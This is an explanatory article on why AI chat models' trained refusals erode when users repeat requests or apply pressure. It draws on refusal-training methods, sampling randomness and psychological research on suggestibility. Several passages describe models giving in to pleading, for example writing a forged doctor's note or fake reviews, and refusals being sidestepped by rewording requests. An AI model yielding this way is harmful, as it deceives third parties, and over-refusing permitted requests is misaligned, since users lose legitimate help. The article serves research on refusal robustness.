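# Why Trained Refusals Erode Under Repeated Questioning and Sustained Conversational Pressure

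## Trained refusals and what changes when a request is repeated

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that generate text one small piece at a time. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as those for weapon instructions, other people's private data or forged documents. A trained refusal is a learned habit of declining a whole class of requests, including ones that never appeared in training. When a user asks again, insists or pleads, some models do what they declined to do a few messages earlier.

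Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take. The assistant declines. The user asks again, says their job is on the line, then asks once more, and the assistant writes the note. The pleading may have worn down the refusal, but the assistant may also have had some chance of writing the note each time it was asked. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models from 13 companies on a scenario of this kind, sending the same four messages regardless of the replies. In 94% of the conversations where a model gave in, it did so in its first reply, before the user had applied any pressure.

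### How developers train refusals

A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. At that stage it continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently refuse any kind of request. Developers then train it to refuse, usually with a combination of methods.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good replies, and training makes each reply more probable, token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). If some of the examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse, and it needs few such examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work by Bianchi and colleagues (2023) in which making refusals about 5% of the examples was often sufficient for the model to reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

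Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, with one reply in each pair marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 such pairs, built to train the model Index SLM in writing, instruction following and safety. For the better reply in the safety pairs, the developers tried refusals written by people but settled on refusals that the model itself had produced under a special instruction.

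In reinforcement learning the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more probable. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. They first had a model answer safety-related requests with the relevant written policy in front of it. They then took the policy out of the prompt and trained on the model's reasoning and answer, so that the model learned to apply the policy unprompted. In the reinforcement stage each reply received a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward was their product:

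*r* = *h* × *s*

A reply that badly breaks the policy has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but gets a small reward, and a refusal that gives its reasons and offers a safe alternative gets a larger one. Each reward is for a single reply to a single prompt and doesn't measure whether a refusal lasts. This training therefore covers persistence only to the extent that the prompts include an earlier refusal and a renewed request.

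The training method also affects how a model computes refusals internally. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training refusals on three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. In all three models, training on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision produced a distinct internal mechanism for refusal. Two models that refuse the same requests may therefore use different mechanisms, and their refusals may not be equally durable.

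### Why the same request can get different answers

All of these methods shift probabilities. None of them installs a rule that says "decline every request of this kind". For an input *x*, the model assigns a probability to each possible reply *y* by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

The probability of a refusal is the sum of P(*y* | *x*) over all replies *y* that decline. Training can push that sum close to 1, but for many requests it stays noticeably lower.

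To produce a reply, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the more likely tokens more strongly, and at 0 it always takes the most likely one (greedy decoding). Suppose the reply about the doctor's note depends on its first word, with a 90% chance of a word that leads to a refusal and a 10% chance of one that leads to the note. At temperature 1, one user in ten gets the note. At temperature 0.5 the odds of a refusal rise from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, so about one user in eighty gets the note, and at temperature 0 nobody should get it.

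*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this variation in four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen sent each of 876 harmful requests to each model 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that start the random draw) at each of four temperatures. Another model then labeled the replies as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one label. The label changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0. Some of these changes are less alarming than they sound, since a move from refusal to a vague partial answer also counts and the judging model was not perfectly consistent. Labels varied most where it is unclear whether a model should refuse. Larsen counted a request as stable if at least 16 of its 20 replies agreed. By that test,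 89% of the requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

Replies to the same request can vary even at temperature 0, partly because servers process requests in batches. The make-up of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The rest of the reply then changes too. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts flipped across repeated greedy runs.

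Commercial models also respond inconsistently to the same request. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took benign requests that six such models had refused once and sent each request four more times as a cold request, meaning alone, as the first message of a fresh conversation. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of the requests drew a mixture of refusals and other replies. The two judging models disagreed on many borderline replies, so Jordan treats these figures only as orders of magnitude. The outcomes of whole conversations also vary between runs. Parikh ran every scene twice per model at temperature 1.0, and the two runs matched about 90% of the time on whether the model held its position.

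A model's average refusal behavior is much steadier than its individual replies. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared the style of refusals from 13 models across two separate collections of replies, and the models' profiles correlated at 0.977. A developer can therefore know quite precisely how a model tends to refuse without being able to predict how it will respond to a particular borderline request.

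### The transcript as input

Repeating a request in the same chat changes the model's input, so the new reply is not just another random draw. A chat model normally carries no memory from one turn to the next (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), so software sends it the conversation from the beginning each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* instructs developers to include the full history in every request, and OpenAI's *conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Both companies can also store the conversation on their servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still has to process the earlier text, and OpenAI bills for all of it as input at each turn.

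When the user asks for the note a second time, the model receives the first request, its own refusal and the new message. Even if the second request matches the first word for word, the model now computes P(reply | request, refusal, request) instead of P(reply | request), and the two can differ. The earlier refusal might make another refusal more likely, or the user's growing distress might make a concession more likely.

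One of Jordan's experiments shows how much earlier text can affect compliance. Nine commercial models received 60 requests, each for a single critical opinion about some kind of real institution, such as an airline or an advertising agency. In one condition, the model had just refused a large request on an unrelated topic. Compared with the cold request, this earlier refusal raised compliance by 16.8 percentage points on Claude Opus 5 and by 10.7 points on Claude Opus 4.5, but lowered it by 11.8 to 30.5 points on five other models. An ordinary factual question, asked and answered beforehand, lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average, though it had no such effect on a second set of requests from public benchmarks. Whether a refusal in the transcript makes the next one more or less likely therefore depends on the model and the request.

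Anthropic lets developers insert their own assistant messages into a transcript, so the earlier replies need not come from the model. Researchers can therefore keep one refusal fixed, word for word, and vary only what the user says next.

### Refusals from a separate filter

Some refusals come from classifiers, separate programs that companies run to inspect the text and block requests or replies in prohibited categories. Jordan distinguishes between blocks by an input classifier, refusals written by the model itself and blocks by a filter on the finished output. The mix varies widely between models. When Claude Opus 5 was tested on 7,664 prompts, the input classifier blocked it 794 times and the model wrote 790 refusals, so about half of the refusals a user would see came from the classifier, not the model. Jordan recorded no input blocks for Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini.

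Pleading is unlikely to get past a filter because the text that triggered it stays in the transcript. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns developers that continuing without a reset will bring further refusals. Jordan goes further, claiming that only the model-written layer can respond to conversational context. That is a little too strong, since a classifier may well judge different text differently, but it is a sensible working rule for deciding which refusals to study.

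Filters can also make it look as if a model has reversed its refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a developer can have a second model answer a request that a classifier stopped, and that later messages in the conversation may then go straight to that second model. In such a case, the answer after a refusal comes from a different model, and no trained refusal has eroded. A study of persistence needs to record whether a filter or the model refused, and which model answered.

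### What a user can do after a refusal

Filters aside, what it means when a model complies after first refusing depends on what the user did in between. The user may have repeated the request, applied pressure without adding information, added relevant information, or changed the request.

Repetition is the simplest case. The user sends the same words again, and the only change is a longer transcript. Content-free pressure, such as "Are you sure?", "please" or "this is ridiculous", expresses doubt, displeasure or insistence but adds no relevant fact or argument. A model that gives way to it may be showing sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy or its own standards. Whether something counts as relevant depends on the reason for the refusal. The threatened job in the doctor's-note scene is a harder case because it is a serious fact, but the reason for refusing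 was that the note would be false, and the threat to the job doesn't change that.

Relevant information can change the grounds for refusing. Suppose the user explains that they really were ill and that their clinic has asked for a draft, which the doctor will check and sign. If that is true, the note is no longer a forgery, and continuing to decline would be over-refusal, which means rejecting an acceptable request. The model usually cannot check the story. Believing a plausible lie is also a mistake, but it is a factual one and needs a different remedy than giving in to mere insistence.

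Finally, the user may ask for something else, such as an honest message to the manager about the missed day. The model can agree to that without reversing its original refusal. Changing what a request asks for can be very effective. Jordan took 265 requests for usable material, all of which had drawn refusals, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of them on every try. Changing only the wording can matter too. Yuan and colleagues show OpenAI's o3, an earlier model with stricter comply-or-refuse training, answering a technical question about pyrotechnics in full and then refusing a more suspiciously worded request for the same facts. The line between repeating a request and changing it is therefore not always sharp, especially in real conversations. In another of Parikh's scenes, the user asks for five fake customer reviews and later wants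 them "just as examples", which both repeats the request and slightly changes it.

### What counts as erosion

A refusal erodes when the conversation itself raises the chance of compliance, beyond what more tries would give. For one and the same request, this means:

P(comply | conversation so far, request again) > P(comply | request alone)

The right-hand side is the compliance rate of the cold request. The comparison matters because repeated tries raise the chance of success even without persuasion. A request that succeeds on 5% of cold tries will succeed at least once in four independent tries about 19% of the time. This is the resampling baseline, and getting the doctor's note at the fourth message is evidence of erosion only if users who ask four times succeed more often than that. The same caution applies to research on deliberate attacks. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a method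 that works over many turns may succeed simply because it has a larger search budget.

If the user has changed the request or added a relevant fact, the baseline must change too. The fair comparison for the clinic story is a new conversation that includes the story in the first request. Any compliance above that level is due to the conversation, and the rest is a reasonable response to the changed request.

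Many published figures don't include a baseline of cold retries, in which the same request is repeated in a new conversation. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), defines a post-refusal failure rate as the share of runs that ended in the unsafe action after the agent first refused a safety-critical request. This rate is useful to people deploying agents, who will care little why a refusal failed. But without cold retries for comparison, the rate can't be used to distinguish an agent that gave way under pressure from one that would have complied on a second try anyway.

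Compliance also comes in degrees. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) grades a reply by whether it supplies none of what the user asked for, a substitute for it, part of it, or essentially all of it. An assistant that first refuses outright and then offers an unsigned template for the doctor's note has partly complied, but a study that counts only finished notes would miss the change.

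## How the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale measures yielding and shifting

Police interviewers may ask a witness the same question more than once, and some witnesses change their answer although they have learned nothing new. The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale measures how readily a person does this. Gisli Gudjonsson, an Icelandic psychologist, developed it in the early 1980s. He needed such a test for his work as an expert witness in English courts, according to *Propriedades Psicométricas da Escala de Sugestionabilidade de Gudjonsson (GSS)* (Souza, 2024), a Brazilian review of research on the scale.

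The interviewer asks a person misleading questions and then criticizes the answers, and the scale scores the effect of each separately. The criticism applies pressure without specifics, since the interviewer says the person made errors but doesn't identify any. Researchers can likewise separate a model's initial refusal from its reply under pressure, because the two may have different causes.

### The procedure

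The interviewer begins by reading a short story aloud. The scale has two versions, GSS 1 and GSS 2, which differ only in their story and questions. The GSS 1 story is about a woman who is robbed on holiday in Spain, and the GSS 2 story is about a couple who save a neighbor's boy from a bicycle accident. *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly* describes the GSS 2 story as 180 words long, with 40 details that count toward a memory score. The person recalls as much of the story as possible immediately after hearing it, and in the standard procedure does so again about 50 minutes later.

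The interviewer then asks 20 questions, of which five are neutral and 15 are leading. Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021) explain in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* that ten of the leading questions invite the person to agree with something false, and five offer a choice between two wrong alternatives. After the last question, the interviewer firmly tells the person that they have "made a number of errors" and must answer the questions again, more accurately. The interviewer says this to everyone, even people who made no errors, and then repeats the same 20 questions.

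The two rounds produce four scores:

- Yield 1 is the number of leading questions the person accepts in the first round, from 0 to 15.
- Yield 2 is the number they accept in the second round, after the criticism, also from 0 to 15.
- Shift is the number of answers that change between the rounds, from 0 to 20. It includes the neutral questions and counts changes in either direction.
- Total Suggestibility is Yield 1 plus Shift, from 0 to 35.

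A shortened example with six questions shows how the scoring works. In an invented story, Ruth leaves her green bag on a train and a student hands it in at the ticket office. One respondent answers as follows.

| Question | Type | First answer | Second answer | Yield 1 | Yield 2 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the student ask for a reward? | Leading | No | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Was the train late? | Leading | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
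| Was the bag black or brown? | Leading | Brown | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Did Ruth's sister meet her at the station? | Leading | Yes | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Did Ruth leave her bag on a train? | Neutral | Yes | Yes | – | – | 0 |
| Did a student hand in the bag? | Neutral | Yes | No | – | – | 1 |
| **Score** | | | | **3** | **3** | **4** |

Total Suggestibility is 3 + 4 = 7. Yield 1 and Yield 2 are equal, so comparing only those two scores would make it seem that the criticism had no effect, although the respondent changed four of the six answers. One change corrected a mistake (the sister) and another replaced a correct answer with a wrong one (the student). Shift therefore measures how unstable the answers are, whether or not they get worse.

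### The Gudjonsson and Clark model

In 1986 Gudjonsson and Noel Clark proposed a model of why people accept false suggestions during questioning, which Bain (2002) describes in detail in *Measuring Interrogative Suggestibility*. For this to happen, the person must be uncertain of the right answer, trust the questioner enough not to suspect a trick, and believe that they ought to know the answer, so that admitting ignorance would feel like a failure. For example, someone asked whether the train was late has a reason to say "yes" if they remember the train journey only vaguely, think the interviewer is honest, and believe that an attentive listener would know the answer.

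Under these conditions a person may yield, but they can still answer "I don't know", as Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026) point out in *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls*. In the model, yielding depends a good deal on how the person copes with the situation. Someone who examines each question critically will resist more suggestions than someone who tries to avoid friction during the interview.

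Criticism affects people differently depending on whether they accept it. A person who accepts it becomes less sure of their memory, and may grow anxious and start looking to the interviewer for cues. Some who accept it treat it as a challenge and read the questions more carefully the second time. Criticism of a whole series of answers should have more effect than criticism of one, since the person can't tell which answers to correct. A person who rejects the criticism will mostly carry on as before, but may become suspicious of the interviewer and resist more strongly. Because the model allows criticism to raise or lower suggestibility, it is realistic but hard to refute.

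### Suggestibility and social compliance

As Bain describes the model, a response is suggestible only if the person privately accepts the suggestion. A respondent who knows that Ruth's bag was green may still answer "brown" to avoid an argument. This is social compliance, which means going along with a demand without privately accepting it.

The difference can matter a great deal in police interviews. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* (Gudjonsson, Giostra and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of Stephen Miller, one of the Cardiff Three. After seven interviews under relentless pressure, Miller began to doubt his own memory of the night his former girlfriend was murdered and said "I could have been there". He later falsely admitted taking part in the stabbing. An innocent suspect who confesses only to get out of the interview room, by contrast, still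 knows the confession is false.

Gudjonsson built a separate questionnaire for social compliance, the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale, with 20 true-or-false statements, mainly about eagerness to please and avoidance of conflict. In the original adult study, people who took it twice, one to three months apart, got similar scores (a correlation of 0.88 out of a maximum of 1). The compliance scale relies on how people describe themselves, whereas the suggestibility scale records what they do under questioning.

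If Shift mainly reflected social compliance, it should correlate with this questionnaire more strongly than Yield 1 does. In the original sample of 119 adults it did, with correlations of 0.53 for Shift and 0.40 for Yield 1. Among 454 Italian schoolchildren, however, Gudjonsson and colleagues found the reverse, 0.17 for Shift and 0.50 for Yield 1. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to …* (Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni, 2026), a later study of 229 Italian adults, reported 0.17 for Shift, 0.25 for Yield 1 and 0.35 for Yield 2. Social compliance plays some part in all of the scores, but the evidence is too inconsistent to treat Shift as a measure of it.

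A newer addition to the procedure, called delayed suggestibility, comes closer to measuring private acceptance. A week after the questioning, the interviewer asks for the story again and counts how many of the false details from the leading questions now appear in it. Among the 229 adults, delayed suggestibility had essentially no correlation with social compliance (−0.03) but correlated with a general belief that one's memory invents things (0.33). Among the schoolchildren, it correlated with Yield 1 (0.22) but not with Shift (0.05). A tendency to change answers under criticism is therefore a poor predictor of whether the suggested details will enter a person's memory.

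### Three ways of resisting a leading question

A person can resist a leading question with a reasoned rejection, a plain "no", or "I don't know". Researchers call a reasoned rejection a "direct explanation". For example, a person asked whether the train was late might answer that the story didn't mention any delay. All three replies score zero on Yield, but psychologists think they reflect different degrees of security.

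The explanation is source monitoring, the ability to tell where a memory or belief came from. To reject a question with a reason, the respondent has to notice that the delay came from the interviewer and not from the story. A plain "no" gives less evidence that they noticed. "I don't know" leaves open the possibility that the train was late, so a person who is already unsure may accept the interviewer's version as the pressure rises or time passes. According to Gudjonsson and colleagues, people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, for example, do not yield or shift unusually often, but they give a disproportionate number of "don't know" replies, which leaves them open to delayed suggestibility as they come to distrust their memory.

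The data on schoolchildren partly support this ranking. Children who gave more reasoned rejections in the first round scored lower on social compliance (a correlation of −0.33). The correlation was weaker for plain "no" answers (−0.22) and weakest for "I don't know" (−0.15). Reasoned rejections and plain "no" answers were also associated with slightly lower delayed suggestibility, but "I don't know" answers were not.

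These correlations call for caution because the three kinds of resistance and Yield 1 always add up to 15. A child who yields more must therefore resist less, so some of the negative correlations simply mirror the positive one for Yield 1. The children also said "I don't know" less than once each on average, which leaves little variation to correlate. "I don't know" is also often a reasonable reply to a question that can't be answered from the story.

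### Is shifting social in origin?

In his first study of the scale, published in 1983, Gudjonsson asked people how confident they were in their answers. Less confident people yielded more, with confidence correlating at −0.29 with Yield 1 and −0.30 with Yield 2. Confidence had no significant correlation with Shift. The usual interpretation is that people yield because they distrust their memory, and change their answers because of social pressure from the interviewer.

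Some experiments support a social explanation of shifting. In *Interrogative Suggestibility: The Role of Interviewer Behaviour*, Bain and Baxter (2000) had an interviewer test 56 people in either a friendly or an abrupt manner, and those treated abruptly had higher Shift and Total scores. Gudjonsson and colleagues cite a study of US special operations personnel in which a highly stressful mock interrogation raised Shift but not Yield 1.

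Other results fit the model less easily. Bain repeated the interviewer comparison on adolescents, expecting a larger effect, but the abrupt manner lowered their scores, significantly so for Yield 2. The rudeness may have made the adolescents suspicious, which the model allows for, but Bain concluded that scores on the scale are not readily predictable.

The study of 229 adults also complicates the finding about confidence, because it linked doubts about memory to shifting. Gudjonsson and colleagues used two questionnaires about memory. One measures whether people think they remember things that never happened, and its scores correlated with Yield 1 (0.34) and Yield 2 (0.30) but not significantly with Shift. On the other, people rate how well their everyday memory works. Those who rated it as worse shifted somewhat more (a correlation of −0.21 between rated memory and Shift) but yielded no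 more than others.

The original argument also has a gap, because a normally confident person may lose confidence for a few minutes after hearing that they made errors. Neither a general questionnaire nor a rating taken before the criticism would detect that. Some researchers therefore link Yield to a lasting distrust of memory and Shift to a temporary distrust created by the situation. In their view, the pressure is social, but it works partly by making people really unsure.

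### Results from 560 students

In the largest test of the German version, Hein and colleagues tested 560 students from the universities of Kiel and Bonn online. The students read the GSS 1 story on a screen, wrote down what they remembered and answered the questions by choosing from a list. The criticism appeared as text. Hein and colleagues compared the students' scores with those from other studies and found them much lower than most.

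| Sample | Format | People | Yield 1 | Yield 2 | Shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German students (Hein and colleagues) | Online | 560 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| German students, same translation | Face to face | 88 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Students, English version | Online | 41 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| General population, English version | Face to face | 157 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
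| General population, Japanese GSS 2 | Online | 442 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 8.5 |

The format probably explains much of why the Yield scores were low. The students could reread the story as often as they liked before the questions, and the answer options explicitly included "I do not know" and, where it applied, "neither of them". Shift scores didn't follow the same pattern. Two of the three online samples changed more answers than either face-to-face sample in the table, so written criticism can evidently lead people to change their answers without an interviewer in the room.

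Hein and colleagues also checked internal consistency, meaning how far the questions behind a score measure the same thing. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For a score made up of *k* questions,

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the questions / variance of the total score)

Alpha is 0 when answers to the questions are unrelated, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of the separate variances. It approaches 1 when people who accept one suggestion tend to accept the others, because the total then varies much more. A common minimum is about 0.7. Alpha was 0.43 for Yield 1, 0.65 for Yield 2 and 0.66 for Shift.

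The reliability of Yield 1 is poor, at least partly because the questions were too easy to resist. On each of 11 of the 15 leading questions, fewer than 10% of the students accepted the suggestion, and questions that almost everyone resists do little to separate suggestible people from the rest. Shift is more reliable, but one person's score is still imprecise. Shift had a standard deviation of 2.06, so the typical error of measurement is 2.06 × √(1 − 0.66), or about 1.2 answers. Two students with Shift scores of 2 and 4 may well not differ in any lasting way.

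### Why Shift and Yield 2 overlap

In the German data, Shift correlated at 0.71 with Yield 2 and at 0.35 with Yield 1. It is tempting to conclude that people who change their answers under criticism are also the people whom leading questions mislead after criticism. But much of the higher correlation comes from the scoring. Let *N* be the number of leading questions that a person accepts only in the second round, *W* the number accepted only in the first, and *O* all other changes, such as those on neutral questions. Then

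Yield 2 = Yield 1 + *N* − *W*

Shift = *N* + *W* + *O*

Every newly accepted suggestion adds a point to both scores. Withdrawn suggestions push the scores apart, but people can withdraw only what they had accepted, and these students had accepted very little. The two scores would therefore tend to rise together even if criticism produced changes at random. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the subscales are "at least partly technically dependent". The correlation with Yield 1 is more independent, but not entirely, because a low Yield 1 also limits how many suggestions a person can withdraw.

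On average, Yield 2 exceeded Yield 1 by only 0.55, although the average Shift score was 1.81 changed answers. About 0.4 of those changes were on the neutral questions, which leaves roughly 1.4 on the leading ones. Newly accepted suggestions outnumbered withdrawn ones by 0.55, and the two together cannot exceed 1.4, so at most about 1 change per student was a newly accepted suggestion. That is at most a little more than half of all the changes. On one question, acceptance rose only from 48% to 52%, yet 26% of the students changed their answer.

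### Criticisms and replies

Critics often question the scale's reliability. Souza combined the published alphas and obtained 0.67 for Shift, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.69, just below the usual minimum. Yield results varied too much between studies for a single average to mean much. Independent scorers did agree almost perfectly in two studies that Bain reviews, with correlations between 0.949 and 0.996. They therefore recognize the same changes, but those changes may not reflect one stable trait. Alphas can also be higher in other groups, such as the Italian schoolchildren, who had 0.82 for both Yield scores and 0.70 for Shift.

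Stability over time is harder to check because people remember the story, so researchers give the same person GSS 1 on one occasion and GSS 2 on another. According to Bain, the correlations between the two versions are significant for all the scores but consistently lowest for Shift. In the German study, the Shift questions also related to the underlying trait differently in men and women and at the two universities, so equal Shift scores may not mean quite the same thing in different groups.

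Critics also object that the scale confuses suggestibility with poor memory. Among the 229 adults, those who recalled less of the story yielded and shifted more. In the dyslexia study, which compared 95 children with dyslexia and 109 without, poor verbal recall and trouble spotting absurd statements accounted for much of the link between dyslexia and suggestibility. Vagni, Giostra and Simione (2024), in *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children*, tested 321 children and found that suggestibility fell with age only in those who were at least moderately good at recounting their own experiences. Gudjonsson and Clark would see these findings as support for their model, in which uncertainty is a cause of yielding. That is a fair reply if the aim is to identify vulnerable witnesses, but it also means that the recall score is needed to tell whether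 a person with a high suggestibility score gives in easily or just remembers little.

A deeper objection is that the scale records only people's answers, so it cannot distinguish someone who believes a suggestion from someone who merely goes along with it. Mastroberardino and Marucci (2013), in *Interrogative suggestibility: Was it just compliance or a genuine false memory?*, asked people after the test where the suggested details had come from. Social compliance was more common than real belief. Yield 1 reflected a mixture of the two, while Shift seemed to come mostly from social compliance. Gudjonsson and colleagues accept that some yielding is social compliance, but reply that their definition of suggestibility requires only that a person accept a message during questioning, not that it later enter their memory. This departs somewhat from Bain's account of the model, which requires private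 acceptance. Delayed suggestibility is a more convincing answer because it adds a measurement that can distinguish belief from compliance.

People may also fake a high score, for example to cast doubt on a confession. When Bain asked participants to pretend to be suggestible, they raised their Yield 1 score but not their other scores, which may help examiners detect faking.

The scale has no control condition for Shift. It counts every change between the rounds as an effect of the criticism, but answers may also change because memory fluctuates or because the leading questions mislead people a second time. Repeating a question can itself act as criticism, since it suggests that the first answer was wrong. To separate these influences, *The relative influence of leading questions and negative feedback on response change* (Baxter, Charles and colleagues, 2012) independently varied the feedback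 (negative or neutral) and the questions (leading or non-leading).

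## Why witnesses change their answers when a question is repeated

Other researchers have tested the effect of repetition alone by repeating questions without the Gudjonsson scale's criticism. Most have studied children, because police often have to rely on a child's account.

### The effect of repetition alone

Krähenbühl and Blades (2006), in *The effect of question repetition within interviews on young children's eyewitness recall*, showed 136 children aged 5, 7 and 9 a live 15-minute presentation. A week later, they interviewed each child once, asking each of 20 questions three times. The children kept the same answers to about three-quarters of the repeated questions. When they changed an answer, they most often did so the second time they heard the question and kept the new answer the third time.

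Children changed their answers more often on questions that the presentation gave them no way to answer, and their accuracy on these questions fell with repetition. If the presenter never mentioned her dog's age, for example, the right reply to "How old is the dog?" is "I don't know". A child who says so and then hears the question again may think the interviewer wants a guess.

In *Effect of Repeated Questioning on Children's Accuracy and Consistency in Eyewitness Testimony*, Krahenbuhl, Blades and Eiser (2009) asked 156 children aged 4 to 9 the same eight questions up to five times, rewording them each time. Over a quarter of the responses to repeated questions changed. Accuracy fell when the children heard a question for the second time, but it did not fall further over three more repetitions. It made almost no difference whether a repetition came immediately or after ten or more other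 questions.

The loss of accuracy from repeating a question can be small. In an experiment in Krähenbühl's doctoral thesis, *The effect of question repetition on young children's eyewitness testimony* (2007), 160 children answered 16 questions three times. They got 51.0% right the first time, 46.3% the second and 47.3% the third. The loss was less than one correct answer per child on average, and all of it came at the first repetition.

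This timing rules out the explanation that children who are unsure just guess afresh each time. If they did, as many answers would change between the second and third askings as between the first and second. Something about hearing a question repeated for the first time seems to prompt the change.

How often witnesses change their answers also depends heavily on their age and on the questions. In a study by Debra Poole and Lawrence White, children and adults watched a brief dispute over a pen. Lyon (2002), a law professor, reports in his review *Applying Suggestibility Research to the Real World* that four-year-olds in that study changed 8% to 16% of their answers to repeated yes/no questions, while everyone aged six and over changed 1% to 2%. Lyon also points out that a changed answer is not necessarily worse. In another experiment he discusses, repetition reduced the number of correct answers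 without increasing the number of wrong ones, partly because some children switched to "I don't know".

### Why real interviews produce fewer contradictions

*The effects of age and delay on responses to repeated questions* covers forensic interviews with 115 children aged 3 to 12 who alleged sexual abuse. When interviewers repeated a question, the children gave the same answer 54.1% of the time, added to it 31.5% of the time and contradicted it 10.8% of the time. Contradictions were more likely when interviewers repeated the question suggestively.

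In *What happens when interviewers ask repeated questions in forensic interviews*, La Rooy and Lamb found an even lower rate, 7%, in 37 British police interviews, even though 62% of the repetitions challenged what the child had just said, for example with "Are you sure about that?" *The effects of question repetition on responses when prosecutors and defense attorneys* analyzed 12,169 repeated questions to 120 children in court and found that the children also seldom contradicted themselves. Defense attorneys repeated about a third of their questions, and 38% of those repetitions were suggestive.

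Part of the gap between laboratory and field results comes from what researchers count as a change. If a child changes the answer to a yes/no question, the new answer has to contradict the old one. In a real interview, the child can often add a detail instead. In 95 police interviews, also from the 1990s, Krähenbühl's thesis found that 75% of responses to repeated questions "changed", more than ten times the rate of contradiction that La Rooy and Lamb reported. But she counted added details as changes, along with any answer that followed a silence, and silence was the most common reason for repeating a question.

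Interviewers in the field also tend to have visible reasons for repeating a question. In the 115 forensic interviews, 53.1% of the repetitions were for clarification, which gives the child little reason to think the answer was wrong. Laboratory interviewers usually repeat a clear question after a clear answer, without explaining why.

Memory probably matters too. La Rooy and Lamb suggest that children remember abuse better than a short staged event and can therefore stick to their account when challenged. Lyon cites experiments that support this. In one, no child who first answered accurately gave a wrong answer when asked again. In another, children who had counted some objects three times were harder to sway than those who had counted once.

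The low field rates suggest that witnesses are consistent, but they are little evidence of accuracy, since researchers rarely know what happened. An experiment described in Krähenbühl's thesis shows that consistent answers can be false. Some children who had not been touched during an event were told to lie about it. They kept to the lie when the interviewer repeated the questions, while children who had been touched and were telling the truth were the least consistent.

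### What a repeated question implies

People seldom repeat a question that someone has just answered clearly. When they do, the listener looks for a reason, and an obvious one is that the answer was wrong. *Is there an equal (amount of) juice?* (Baucal, Arcidiacono and Budjevac, 2012) gives the example of a parent who asks "Did you wash your hands?", hears "Yes" and asks again. The child understands that the parent doesn't believe the answer.

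This conversational explanation doesn't settle whether the child comes to doubt the answer or only wants to please the adult, which is called social compliance.

Much of the evidence comes from a dispute over an experiment by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. He showed children two equal rows of objects and asked whether the rows had the same number. He then spread one row out and asked again. Young children often said "the same" the first time and "more" the second, and Piaget concluded that they didn't yet understand that spacing doesn't change the number. His critics suspected that the children understood this but took the second question as a request for a different answer.

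Susan Rose and Marion Blank tested this by asking only once, after the rows had changed. First graders made fewer than half as many errors. In a later study, children aged four to six watched puppets make the usual mistake. They tended to say the puppet gave its answer to please the grown-up rather than because it believed it.

Lyon describes two experiments that separate the effect of repetition from that of the adult's action, and repetition alone seems to mislead few children. In one, the experimenter asked about the rows, dropped something on the floor and asked again without touching the rows. Only 12.5% of the children changed their answer, compared with about half in the standard task. In the other, 6% changed their answer, again compared with about half. Children seem to need a further hint that a new answer is expected, and an adult deliberately rearranging the objects provides one.

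Baucal and colleagues tested the idea on 104 Serbian first graders. In the standard version of the task, the experimenter pours the juice from one of two identical glasses into a taller, thinner one. In their modified version, the new glass had the same shape as the old one, so the juice looked the same afterwards. Even so, 58 children changed their answer, perhaps because the pouring itself hinted that they should.

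Eleven of these 58 children passed the standard task, which repeats the question in the same way. If repetition alone had misled the 58, none should have passed. The order of the tasks also mattered. 68% of the children changed their answer when the modified task came first, compared with 44% when it came second. Baucal and colleagues conclude that the repeated question is not the only cause.

### When the asker knows the answer

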